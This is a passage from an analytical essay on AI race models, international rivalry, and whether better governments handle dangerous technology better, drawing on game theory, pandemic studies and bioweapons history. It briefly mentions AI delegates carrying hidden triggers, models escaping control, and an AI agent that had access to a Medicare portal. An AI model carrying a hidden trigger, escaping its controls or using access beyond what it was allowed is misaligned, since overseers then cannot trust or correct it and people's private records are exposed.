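This simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can keep its safety level as high as *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* exceeds 1, without the follower gaining by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also reaches it for a race between two states in which the better performer always wins.

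| Enmity | Leader's safety level, lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster, lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster, lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 50% |

For instance, with a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.4 and the leader's safety at 0.5, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to draw level. Winning that way is worth 0.3 to the follower, and so is letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with safety just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.36 it would get by staying behind.

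Rivalry can therefore override caution even when everyone is well informed. At full enmity, both teams know that the leader's project has an 80% chance of ending in disaster, yet neither can do better for itself by changing course alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy and hinders public debate about the dangers. Rivalry could then make decisions worse as well as limit what good decisions can achieve.

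In the formula, halving enmity also raises safety as much as doubling the lead does, unless the leader has already reached complete safety. Enmity depends partly on values, because a government that cares about foreigners' prosperity loses less when a foreign project succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

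But enmity also depends on what a government expects its rival to do with the technology. Amodei fears a Chinese lead because he expects the Chinese Communist Party to use AI for repression. Americans who cared more about people in China would have at least as much reason to fear that. Better aims in Beijing would reduce this fear, and a believable promise to share power and wealth might too.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation for two teams uses only the follower's. The leader has to cut corners because its rival is tempted to. Lowering only the leader's enmity would leave its safety level at *d*/*e*, while lowering the follower's would let the leader take more care. Someone who wants to reduce the danger by improving governments therefore has a reason to work on the state in second place, even if they are sure it will stay there.

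A cautious leader can still reduce the danger if it can irrevocably commit to safety. Suppose that at full enmity, with a lead of 0.2, the leader commits to complete safety. The follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to a little over 20%. The leader gets nothing it values, because at full enmity its rival's success is worthless to it. A government that counted everyone's interests might accept that outcome, but the follower would have to believe the commitment even though the leader would always be tempted to speed up again.

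A larger lead isn't safer in every model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states deploy a risky technology before learning to make it safe. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. If that is right, using chip controls to widen the lead over a hostile and still capable China could make China take more risks.

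### When states fear disaster more

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. Most people would rather live under a rival's dominance than die, and changing the assumption changes the result a lot. If a disaster is worth −*C* instead of 0, a leader with lead *d* and enmity *e* can keep its safety as high as *d*(1 + *C*)/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60% if a disaster is as bad as victory is good (*C* = 1). If it is four times as bad (*C* = 4), the leader can be completely safe.

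*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility for two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause. In the model, each state's choice depends on the ratio of how bad loss of control would be to how good a safe victory would be. For evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with a fairly predictable result, each will pause as long as the other does if the ratio is above about 1.6, and will pause even if the other keeps racing if it is above about 8.9. Between those thresholds, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

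Unevenly matched states are harder to stop from racing. If one state would win 88% of the time when both race, it will pause on its own once the ratio passes about 1.4, but the weaker state will keep racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6, even if its rival has paused. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". A cautious leader gives the follower an opening, so stopping the race would take better judgement or different aims in both governments.

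Decision quality matters in this model because leaders act on the danger they perceive. A government that underestimates how bad loss of control would be may race when pausing would serve its own interests. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing the AI safety institutes that several countries set up after experts raised the alarm in 2023. This is fairly weak evidence, because setting up an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and the US president has since rejected calls to slow down. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

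The paper also acknowledges that its model, like most of these race models, is limited by treating each state as one rational decision-maker. In reality, officials and parties pursue their own goals, and an American president's party has to think about the next election. Because the model assumes governments already choose well, it shows what pressure to race would remain if reformers succeeded, but it doesn't show that helping governments choose well is useless.

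### What rivals know about each other

Karnofsky's main concrete proposal for governments was better intelligence on other countries' AI, so that nobody starts a race out of paranoia. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge often makes the race more dangerous. In one case, two teams are at full enmity, and each has a capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

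A team that sees a rival just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing has little reason to, because it may already be winning. But knowing everything can be safer than knowing only one's own capability when enmity is lower and precautions slow teams down more relative to differences in capability. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both know everything.

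Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race, so that the weaker state sometimes wins and a small advantage matters less. When it matters little enough, it is safer for states to know each other's strength than for each to know only its own. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger when they discover they are close. One of their historical examples is the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961, when the United States learned of its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

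Better intelligence about the rival would have calmed that race because the rival was much weaker than it seemed. It would do less to calm American officials if Chinese developers really are only a few months behind. Such intelligence may also be more useful when states can respond to what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can reward a rival's restraint.

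*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the leader can wait for safety knowledge to catch up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can be stable. Transparency makes waiting easier to sustain, because when progress is hidden, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

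Their model concerns firms that care only about profit, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China. They mention that firms would race in fewer circumstances if they counted some of the harm to society. This is one of the few places in this literature where better aims directly limit when a race occurs.

Whether rivals trust each other to act rationally also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that would each like to stop if the other did, but worry that the other is a "crazy type" that never will. Two rational firms will race until disaster if that worry is strong enough, but are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high. Faster detection of a rival's decision to stop can at first make matters worse, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

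This makes a state's reputation for competence valuable to its rival as well as to itself. Washington would find it easier to halt a training run if it believed that Beijing understood the danger and could make its companies obey, and Beijing would need to believe the same about Washington. An erratic government that secretly intended to stop would gain little from that intention, because its rival would have little reason to expect it to stop.

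Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Firms may keep racing even when they expect that achieving artificial general intelligence would do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. According to the same account, a firm can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to go more slowly itself. A government can make such commitments binding on domestic companies, but no authority can make them binding on governments.

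*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives a little evidence about how people behave under this kind of pressure. Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and receive a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback.

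Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafely, and neither did their general attitude to risk. The researchers had registered both tests in advance. In later exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more than players who were ahead. These findings fit the view that rivalry matters more than personal caution, but other researchers should try to repeat them before anyone relies on them. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had it, whereas everyone would suffer if a state lost control of its AI.

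### Reforms that may come too late

Karnofsky had suggested working towards a better "Country X", but he did not make general reform his own priority. When a reader brought up better institutions, he replied that this was a good goal and that some of the work excited him. But he thought it was a big problem that institutions may take longer to improve than AI takes to arrive. He also found it very hard to identify reforms that would improve all decision-making, since the long-run effects of, for example, a new voting system are difficult to predict as circumstances change.

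He preferred to find specific measures that would reduce the largest risks first, and only then ask which institutional changes would help the world judge and act on them. He therefore worked on safety standards for AI and on "nearcasting", which means planning for transformative AI as if it will arrive soon, in a world much like today's.

In the training-run case, someone following this method would decide that a government must be able to halt a dangerous run within days, find that no agency clearly has that power, and press for a law to create it. A general reformer might instead try to improve how officials forecast or how voters elect the legislature, hoping that a better government would eventually see the need for such a law. The specific approach is quicker and makes it easier to tell whether anything has changed. But it depends on choosing the right measure, since a power to halt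 any project would do little good if the real danger were a president using AI to stay in office.

Dafoe advises safety researchers to concentrate on problems that the market will not solve in time, since commercial pressure already pushes companies to make their AI systems do what customers ask. He compares this to inventing the seatbelt before the car. Governments could choose reforms the same way. A legal power that officials will need on the first day of an emergency is a better candidate than general improvements that competition will soon force on every agency.

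How much the mismatch matters depends on when transformative AI arrives, and forecasts differ by decades. Amodei, who runs a company that benefits when investors expect powerful AI soon, thinks his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" will very probably exist within a few years. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a survey published in 2022 in which experts, on average, gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all job tasks by 2060. That is a more demanding milestone than Amodei's, and the survey predates much of the recent progress, so experts today would probably give an earlier date. Roussel and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

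One could choose between general reform and a specific measure without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it arrives soon, because there is little time to prepare, and 10% if it arrives late. Suppose also that a general reform would remove a fifth of the risk if finished in time, while a specific measure would remove only a twentieth but take much less time.

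| | AI comes soon | AI comes late | Average, if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the general reform is ready | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Chance that the specific measure is ready | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Risk removed by the general reform | 0.6 points | 1.4 points | 1.0 point |
| Risk removed by the specific measure | 1.35 points | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |

The specific measure and the general reform reduce risk by nearly the same amount on average, even though the general reform will probably come too late. Someone as confident as Amodei that advanced AI will arrive soon should prefer the specific measure, while someone who thinks it will probably take decades should prefer the general reform, if they trust the estimate that the reform would remove a fifth of the risk. That estimate is the hardest number in the example to obtain, and Karnofsky's doubt about predicting the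 effects of reforms applies to it.

The example also assumes, perhaps too strictly, that a reform is worthless if it arrives after the AI does. If the transition takes many years, as it would if AI spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did, governments would keep making important decisions after the first transformative systems appeared. A reform that came too late for the first decision could still improve later ones, unless the first led to a loss of control.

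### Crises and AI tools

Institutions sometimes change quickly. Japan's rulers had resisted Western technology for generations before Perry's visit led to the country's transformation, and Britain opened an AI safety institute within months of expert warnings in 2023. A frightening but survivable AI accident might likewise make governments act much faster than they do now.

Reformers cannot count on this, though. The accident may be too large to recover from, or may leave officials days instead of years to act. Fear of a rival also tends to speed up some reforms more than others. Perry's ships gave Japan an urgent reason to become stronger and better informed, but no reason to become more generous. By the Second World War, it was fighting for control of Asia.

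AI itself might help governments think and negotiate faster. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe described the Habermas Machine, a system from his employer, Google DeepMind, that uses language models to summarise a group's views on a political question and write a statement its members can agree on. The company's researchers reported that the system wrote better statements of common ground than the people they had hired to do the same job. This is encouraging for citizens' assemblies and perhaps for legislatures. But the participants did not command armies or face elections, and finding words that people accept is easier than getting rival governments to keep a promise.

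Dafoe also imagines AI delegates that bargain on behalf of two parties inside a sealed system, which would release only a proposed deal or the news that there isn't one. Negotiators often hide what they would accept, because revealing it weakens their position, and so they miss deals that would benefit both sides. The delegates could discuss such secrets freely. This might make it easier for the United States and China to agree on limits to training, provided each government trusted both delegates and the system that held them.

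That trust could be hard to earn. Dafoe doubts that more capable AI systems will automatically cooperate well enough to solve the world's coordination problems. People can understand one another fairly well because they share a biology and much of their culture, and democracies can read each other's newspapers. An AI delegate could have unfamiliar goals, and its makers might have hidden a trigger in it that would completely change its behaviour. A government would be unwise to let such a system negotiate on its behalf without a way to inspect the system.

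Speed is a separate danger. Wiblin worried that AI systems running two armed forces could go through a cycle of threat and counter-threat in minutes, where human leaders would have taken days or weeks. Something similar happened in finance in 2010, when trading algorithms wiped trillions of dollars off share values on paper. Emergency rules then halted trading and let the exchanges undo the trades, but armed forces have no equivalent way to cancel an attack.

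Evidence from inside governments is more modest. The fraud-detection system that Bullock and colleagues describe gave tax officials better information but did not make them act on it promptly. MacAskill expects governments to be slow to adopt AI advisers. A government that wants such tools to help in an AI emergency would have to buy and test them, and decide who must respond to their warnings, before the emergency begins.

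## Do better governments handle dangerous technology better?

Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that the quality of a government affects what it does with a dangerous technology. The case for reform depends on this assumption, and so does the case for wanting Washington to lead rather than Beijing. Others expect rivalry between states to keep the effect small. No government has handled transformative AI yet, so the evidence has to come from other emergencies and weapons, studies of national leaders, and how governments have treated today's weaker AI systems.

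### Leaders who died in office

An economy may improve under a new leader for reasons unrelated to that leader, because voters and plotters often remove leaders when the economy is already doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They studied 57 of these deaths, after excluding the 28 assassinations, which might have had economic causes, and the deaths for which they could not estimate an effect on growth.

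For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. They tested whether growth shifted by more than it normally does in either direction, since the death of a good leader should lower growth and the death of a bad one should raise it. The average change was almost exactly zero, but the variance of these shifts was 31% higher than it would be if leaders made no difference.

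The size of the effect follows from a short formula. Let *J* be the ratio of the variance they observed to the variance they would expect if leaders didn't matter, σ the usual variation in annual growth, and *T* the number of years on each side of the death. If successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders chosen at random, then one standard deviation of leader quality changes growth by

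θ = σ√((J − 1)/T)

With σ at 6 percentage points, *J* at 1.312 and *T* at 5, this comes to about 1.5 percentage points a year. A leader one standard deviation above average is better than about five in six other leaders. After ten years under such a leader, the country's economy would be roughly 15% larger than under an average one. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is bigger.

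Jones and Olken found the effect in autocracies, where they estimated it at 2.1 points, but detected none in democracies. It was strongest in autocracies with no legislature or political party to constrain the leader. In their data, China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after his death in 1976.

The design is unusually good for this kind of question. When Jones and Olken pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should, and earlier growth did not predict when leaders would die. But the sample included only about 22 democratic leaders, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect among them. The result is also little help in judging a particular president or party secretary, as *Leader Value Added* points out.

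The finding gives some support to worries about AI in the hands of malevolent or reckless leaders of unconstrained governments. Mao is one of the most dramatic cases, but the finding is harder to apply to China than his example suggests, because Jones and Olken found no effect among autocrats whose regimes had political parties, and China has a very strong one. The choice of American president could still be important. Congress and the courts limit what a president can do to the economy, but they may limit his use of a military AI system in a crisis much less.

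Growth is also very different from safety. Jones and Olken also studied wars, which are more relevant here, and found no unusual change in foreign or civil conflict after a leader's death. They warned that wars may be too rare for their method to detect an effect. For example, if a new war began in 2% of country-years, the five years after all 57 deaths would contain about six new wars. A change of leader would have to alter that number a lot before anyone could distinguish the effect from chance, and the disasters people fear from AI are much rarer than wars.

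Finally, "leader quality" in this study means whatever a leader contributes to growth, so it combines aims and judgement. Samora Machel nationalised all private land in Mozambique, and the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year while he ruled. After he died in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the insurgents, and growth averaged 2.4% a year. Growth figures can't show whether his successor had different aims from Machel or better judgement about how to achieve the same ones.

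### Pandemic scores and pandemic deaths

Before COVID-19 tested governments, experts had scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 in the 2019 Global Health Security (GHS) Index. The scores covered each country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its compliance with international norms, and its wider political and social risks. The United States came first with 83.5, and the world average was 40.2. China came 51st with 48.2, according to the World Economic Forum (2020).

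The United States ranked first on the GHS Index but was doing badly a few months into the pandemic. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19*, published at the time, argues that capacity is not enough if a government fails to use it, and that effective political leadership matters too. It also points to weaknesses that the overall score had hidden. The United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government.

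Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues carried out the most thorough early test in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (The Lancet, 2022). They compared infection rates and the share of infected people who died across 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using modelled estimates intended to correct for unreported infections and deaths. They first adjusted infection rates for factors such as altitude, season and national income, and death rates among the infected for factors such as age and body weight. Then they tested whether the remaining differences were associated with preparedness, healthcare, trust or the quality of government.

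Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either outcome. Burundi and the Dominican Republic had low scores but did fairly well after the adjustments. Measures of government effectiveness, state fragility, electoral democracy and populism had no statistically significant association either. Corruption did, and more corrupt countries had more infections. The largest associations were with trust. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least the Danish level would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and raising people's trust in one another to that level would have prevented about 40%.

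Bollyky and colleagues concluded that preparedness scores fail to account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. They may be right, but they didn't measure leadership, and their measures of political systems explained little. It is also quite uncertain whether trust reduced infections. Some of the trust surveys took place during the pandemic, so governments may have earned trust by handling it well. People may also trust a government because it is honest and competent, in which case trust would be as much a sign of good government as an alternative to it. The background factors left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained, and the researchers say their design cannot identify causes.

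The comparison between the United States and China is especially awkward. China's estimated infection rate was 1 per 1,000 people, compared with 433 per 1,000 worldwide, so China, ranked 51st, had apparently done far better than almost every other country. But the estimates depend partly on what governments reported, and they stop in September 2021, more than a year before China abandoned its "zero-COVID" policy. China's early record shows that its government could impose very strict controls and keep them in place, but not that the controls justified the burden on the people who lived under them or that the government planned well for ending them.

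A year later, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) got a more favourable result for preparedness. It studied excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, in 183 countries. Old people were far more likely to die of COVID-19, and well-prepared countries tend to have older populations, so the researchers divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the same rate as Americans of that age. Suppose a young country and an old one each have 5,000 excess deaths, but the American rates predict 2,000 for the young country and 10,000 for the old one. Their ratios are then 2.5 and 0.5, which means the old country did better for its age mix.

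Before this adjustment, higher scores were associated with slightly more deaths, though the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Afterwards, they were associated with fewer deaths (correlation −0.39). Allowing for national income, a country with a score five points higher had a ratio about 0.21 lower. The index's measure of government effectiveness had a stronger correlation than the index as a whole, at −0.60, though that figure does not allow for income.

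This apparent benefit of competent government disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues switched to estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization and The Economist. Those estimates rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths, so the original figures may still be better, but the finding is fragile because it depends on the choice of estimates. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the GHS Index, as the index's organisation disclosed when it publicised the study.

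Part of the early puzzle was that better governments recorded infections more completely. According to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, each 10% increase in a country's index score was associated with about a 15% increase in the completeness of its infection data, after adjusting for income. A government that tests widely can therefore appear to do worse than one that doesn't. The same could easily happen with AI, because a country that requires companies to report dangerous incidents will have more of them on record than a country with no such requirement.

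Much of the apparent benefit of pandemic preparedness may have been a benefit of being rich. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all of them, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average than emerging economies and generally had fewer excess deaths. When the researchers compared advanced economies only with one another, and emerging economies only with one another, the association between preparedness and mortality weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant.

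Preparedness may still have helped. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect. Good government may also be part of the reason some countries are rich, so controlling for income removes any effect it had by raising income. In 2021, Jang and colleagues found significant associations for two of the index's six parts, early detection and the wider political and social environment. Early detection is the more useful clue for AI, because governments can practise noticing dangers early.

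All these studies measured infections or deaths inside each country, which even a completely selfish government would want to keep down, so they test decision quality and power at most. A test of values would measure what governments did for people in other countries. Bollyky and colleagues had to restrict their vaccination analysis to richer countries because so many poorer ones couldn't get vaccines. Competent governments had looked after their own citizens first, roughly as critics of value-neutral reform would expect.

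### Two governments and the same weapon

The United States and the Soviet Union, as rivals, faced the same decision about biological weapons at the same time and chose differently. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced the end of the American offensive programme. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes the announcement as highly unusual and unexpected. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty banning these weapons, which the Soviet Union initially opposed but accepted in 1971.

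The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. At the same time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it was starting a massive expansion of its offensive programme, which continued under the Russian Federation into the 1990s. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. These worked under the cover of bodies such as the health and agriculture ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug company.

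Some officials knew their government was lying. In 1990 the United States and Britain formally accused Moscow of breaking the convention, and Biopreparat helped write the reply. The deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, told the scientist who delivered it, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to a presentation published by CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

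The American decision came out of a fairly good process, but the motives people have suggested for it are mostly self-interested, which weakens the case that the democracy had better aims. The National Security Council began a review in May 1969 and heard from the military chiefs, the president's scientific advisers and the State Department before Nixon decided. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it plausible that defence planners feared poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. Secret trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, so by renouncing them Nixon could falsely suggest that they weren't worth having. He was also under heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

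On that account, Nixon's government correctly concluded that it would be safer in a world where nobody had these weapons. It made a good decision in the ordinary national interest, which also protected many foreigners. The decision is also a counterexample to the idea that military competition always forces governments to keep a technology their rivals might use, because the United States stopped first, during the Cold War, without waiting for a treaty. However, it could do so because it still had nuclear weapons. A government that thought advanced AI would decide which country was strongest would find AI much harder to give up.

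The American record was also more mixed than the announcement suggests. In their history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas argue that American intelligence operatives spread false stories after 1969 which persuaded Soviet leaders that the United States was still secretly making germ weapons. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes them as writing that this may have led to the "massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme. If they are right, one part of the US government was undermining the work of another.

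This makes the Soviet case hard to classify. Moscow's aims were bad by almost any standard, since it was willing to break a treaty to build weapons of mass slaughter. It was competent enough to run dozens of institutes behind civilian fronts for nearly two decades. But if its leaders expanded the anthrax programme to match an American one that didn't exist, they were also badly informed, and better intelligence might have reduced the danger without any change in their aims. Comparing one pair of countries can't show how much aims, competence and information each contributed to the outcome.

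The convention had no way to detect violations. American officials thought Moscow would never accept inspections on its territory, and the US negotiator called the convention a gentleman's agreement (Cross, 2021). The Soviet Union violated it while the United States complied. An AI treaty without verification could fail in the same way, however good one side's government was. It might even leave the compliant side worse off, which is a strong reason to work on methods for checking data centres before any treaty is signed.

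### The atomic plan of 1946

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control is the usual example of better decision-makers nearly changing history. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous stages, such as uranium mining and the production of bomb material, so that a country would alert everyone if it seized a plant or built its own. The Baruch Plan added that no country could veto punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union would not give up its Security Council veto, and it wanted the bomb banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were introduced. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

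Dafoe's account of Groves and Baruch shows that individuals made American decisions worse than they had to be. But the United States and the Soviet Union were also bargaining over Eastern Europe, the Soviets were spying on the bomb project, businesses wanted a share of nuclear energy, and public opinion was shifting.

Whether better American officials would have changed the outcome depends mostly on how the Soviets would have responded. Suppose better officials had raised the chance of a fair and workable American offer from 30% to 80%. If Stalin would have accepted such an offer half the time, the chance of international control would have risen from 15% to 40%. If he would have accepted it one time in fifty, the chance would have risen from 0.6% to 1.6%. Stalin wanted his own bomb and distrusted any inspection of Soviet territory, so one in fifty seems closer to the truth. Similarly, the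 value of an American offer to limit AI training runs depends on how Beijing would respond.

### How governments have used their powers over AI

The record on AI since the start of 2025 is the most relevant but the least conclusive, because there are few outcomes to compare. Governments can still be compared by which powers they have used and on whose behalf.

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI by law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to society at large and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which gives officials power they can use against an unwilling company. Britain has relied more on expertise than compulsion, through a government institute that tests models with the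 developers' agreement. This may give British officials a better understanding of the models than their European counterparts have, but a developer could stop cooperating when it mattered most.

China also has compulsory rules. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on what their systems produce, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules protect personal data and forbid discrimination and content that threatens state power or the socialist system. China therefore has a working procedure for checking AI systems before release, which many people in Washington and London want for their own countries. Much of what officials check for is danger to the party. They could use the same procedure to test whether a model might escape control, but its existence doesn't show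 that they give that risk the same priority.

In the United States, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 could be a quick way to get audits and outside evaluation in place while Congress argues, but it gives the government no clear legal way to respond if one of the six companies later refuses. The administration was much more willing to use compulsion in February, when it took only days to penalise Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use.

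Washington can therefore act fast against an AI company when it wants to, and when it chooses to do so is some evidence of its aims. Officials used compulsion to protect the armed forces' freedom of action but relied on persuasion to reduce the risks of frontier models. China's government has similarly used its firmest rules where its own control was at stake. The resemblance is limited, because a court overturned the broadest American penalty. American officials also appear to have made their decision poorly, since they wrote their justification only after they had begun to act.

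The United States and China have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Agreeing to talk commits neither side to much, so it is weak evidence that either has good aims. The dialogue would be stronger evidence if one of them accepted a limit it would rather have avoided, or told the other about an accident it could have hidden. Talks can still be useful before then, because rivals who understand each other's fears are less likely to race because of a misunderstanding.

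Australia's government was late to learn that an OpenAI agent had had access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There is no reason to think that officials cared too little about citizens' health records, but they could not respond to a problem they did not know about. Good intentions were not enough without the ability to detect the problem or a rule requiring someone to report it promptly.

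The strictness of these governments' laws is a poor basis for ranking them. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so strict EU rules fall mostly on foreign companies and burden European voters relatively little. If the leading laboratories were in Europe, the EU might well be writing voluntary accords. A government's position in the race affects both how much it regulates and how much danger its companies create, so it is almost impossible to separate the effect of good aims from that of having less at stake in the industry.

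### What finding would settle it

The evidence leans towards the view that governments that make better decisions handle dangerous technology better. Nixon's review, the value of early detection in the pandemic and Groves's misjudgement of the American monopoly all suggest that governments do better against shared dangers when they learn the facts and act on them. No single case is strong, and broad scores of state capacity have been poor predictors of which governments will use the capacity they have. There is less evidence that governments with better values handle dangerous technology better. The Soviet programme shows what a capable government with bad aims can do, but there is no equally clear case of a government making a large sacrifice to protect foreigners or future generations from a technology it controlled. The American renunciation comes closest, but it can be explained without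 any concern for either group.

Confounding is worst in comparisons between countries. Rich countries have better officials, better hospitals, older populations and more complete records, and adjusting statistically for one of these differences often distorts another. In AI, too few countries matter for adjustment to work. The study of leaders' deaths avoids most of this confounding, but only because it uses an outcome that changes every year and that economists can measure almost everywhere.

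A better test would give many governments the same warning at the same time. Suppose a widely used AI model had a dangerous flaw, and its developer told 40 governments on the same day. Researchers who had already scored those governments' decision quality and published their predictions could record how long each took to confirm the flaw, tell the public and restrict the model. They would need to compare countries with similar wealth and similar stakes in the industry. If the governments with higher scores consistently acted sooner and made fewer false accusations, that would be good evidence that decision quality matters for AI itself. If they did no better, reformers would have to explain why they expect decision quality to matter in a larger emergency.

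Almost any government has an interest in protecting its own citizens, so testing whether better values reduce the risk requires cases where the danger falls mainly abroad. A handful of these would be more informative than another ranking of countries. For example, a government might discover that a model made by one of its companies is being used to attack hospitals in another country, and that the company would lose its lead if the model were withdrawn. The claim that better values reduce the risk would have real support if governments that give more weight to foreigners in areas such as aid and vaccine sharing were also the ones that withdrew such models, even when a leading company of their own stood to lose.

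## Can outsiders improve a government?

Better governments may handle dangerous technology better, but most of those who propose improving them are outsiders whom officials can usually ignore: researchers, charities, companies, campaigners or foreign states. Researchers have tested a few of the outsiders' methods in randomised trials, which are better evidence than comparisons between countries. But the trials mostly concern small decisions, in governments that agreed to take part.

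### Changing what officials care about

The most direct attempt to change officials' aims took place at a civil service academy in Pakistan. *Altruism in Governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) studied all 213 officers who entered the service in one year. The paper calls them junior deputy ministers, but they were newly recruited career civil servants, mostly in their twenties, who had passed a competitive examination. In a survey of an earlier intake, 70% had said they joined for the perks and power rather than for public service.

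The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group of 53 watched a recorded lecture of about 18 minutes arguing that empathy would help their careers. Its examples included Google, a profit-seeking company that pays to train its staff in empathy, and former officials who were famous for both their kindness and their records. A second group heard that empathy can grow, a third heard both messages, and a fourth heard a lecture on macroeconomics. Everyone wrote a short summary and discussed the lecture online two weeks later.

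Only the lecture on the usefulness of empathy had a clear effect.

| Behaviour | Time after the lecture | Difference from the macroeconomics group |
|---|---|---|
| Giving money to a stranger in a game | 2 weeks | 6 percentage points |
| Giving money to UNICEF for vaccines | 2 weeks | 20 points |
| Agreeing to give blood, or booking an appointment | 2 months | about 25 points |
| Visiting an orphanage instead of attending a talk | 4 months | about 20 points |
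| Volunteering to teach in a poor school for a week | 6 months | about 20 points |

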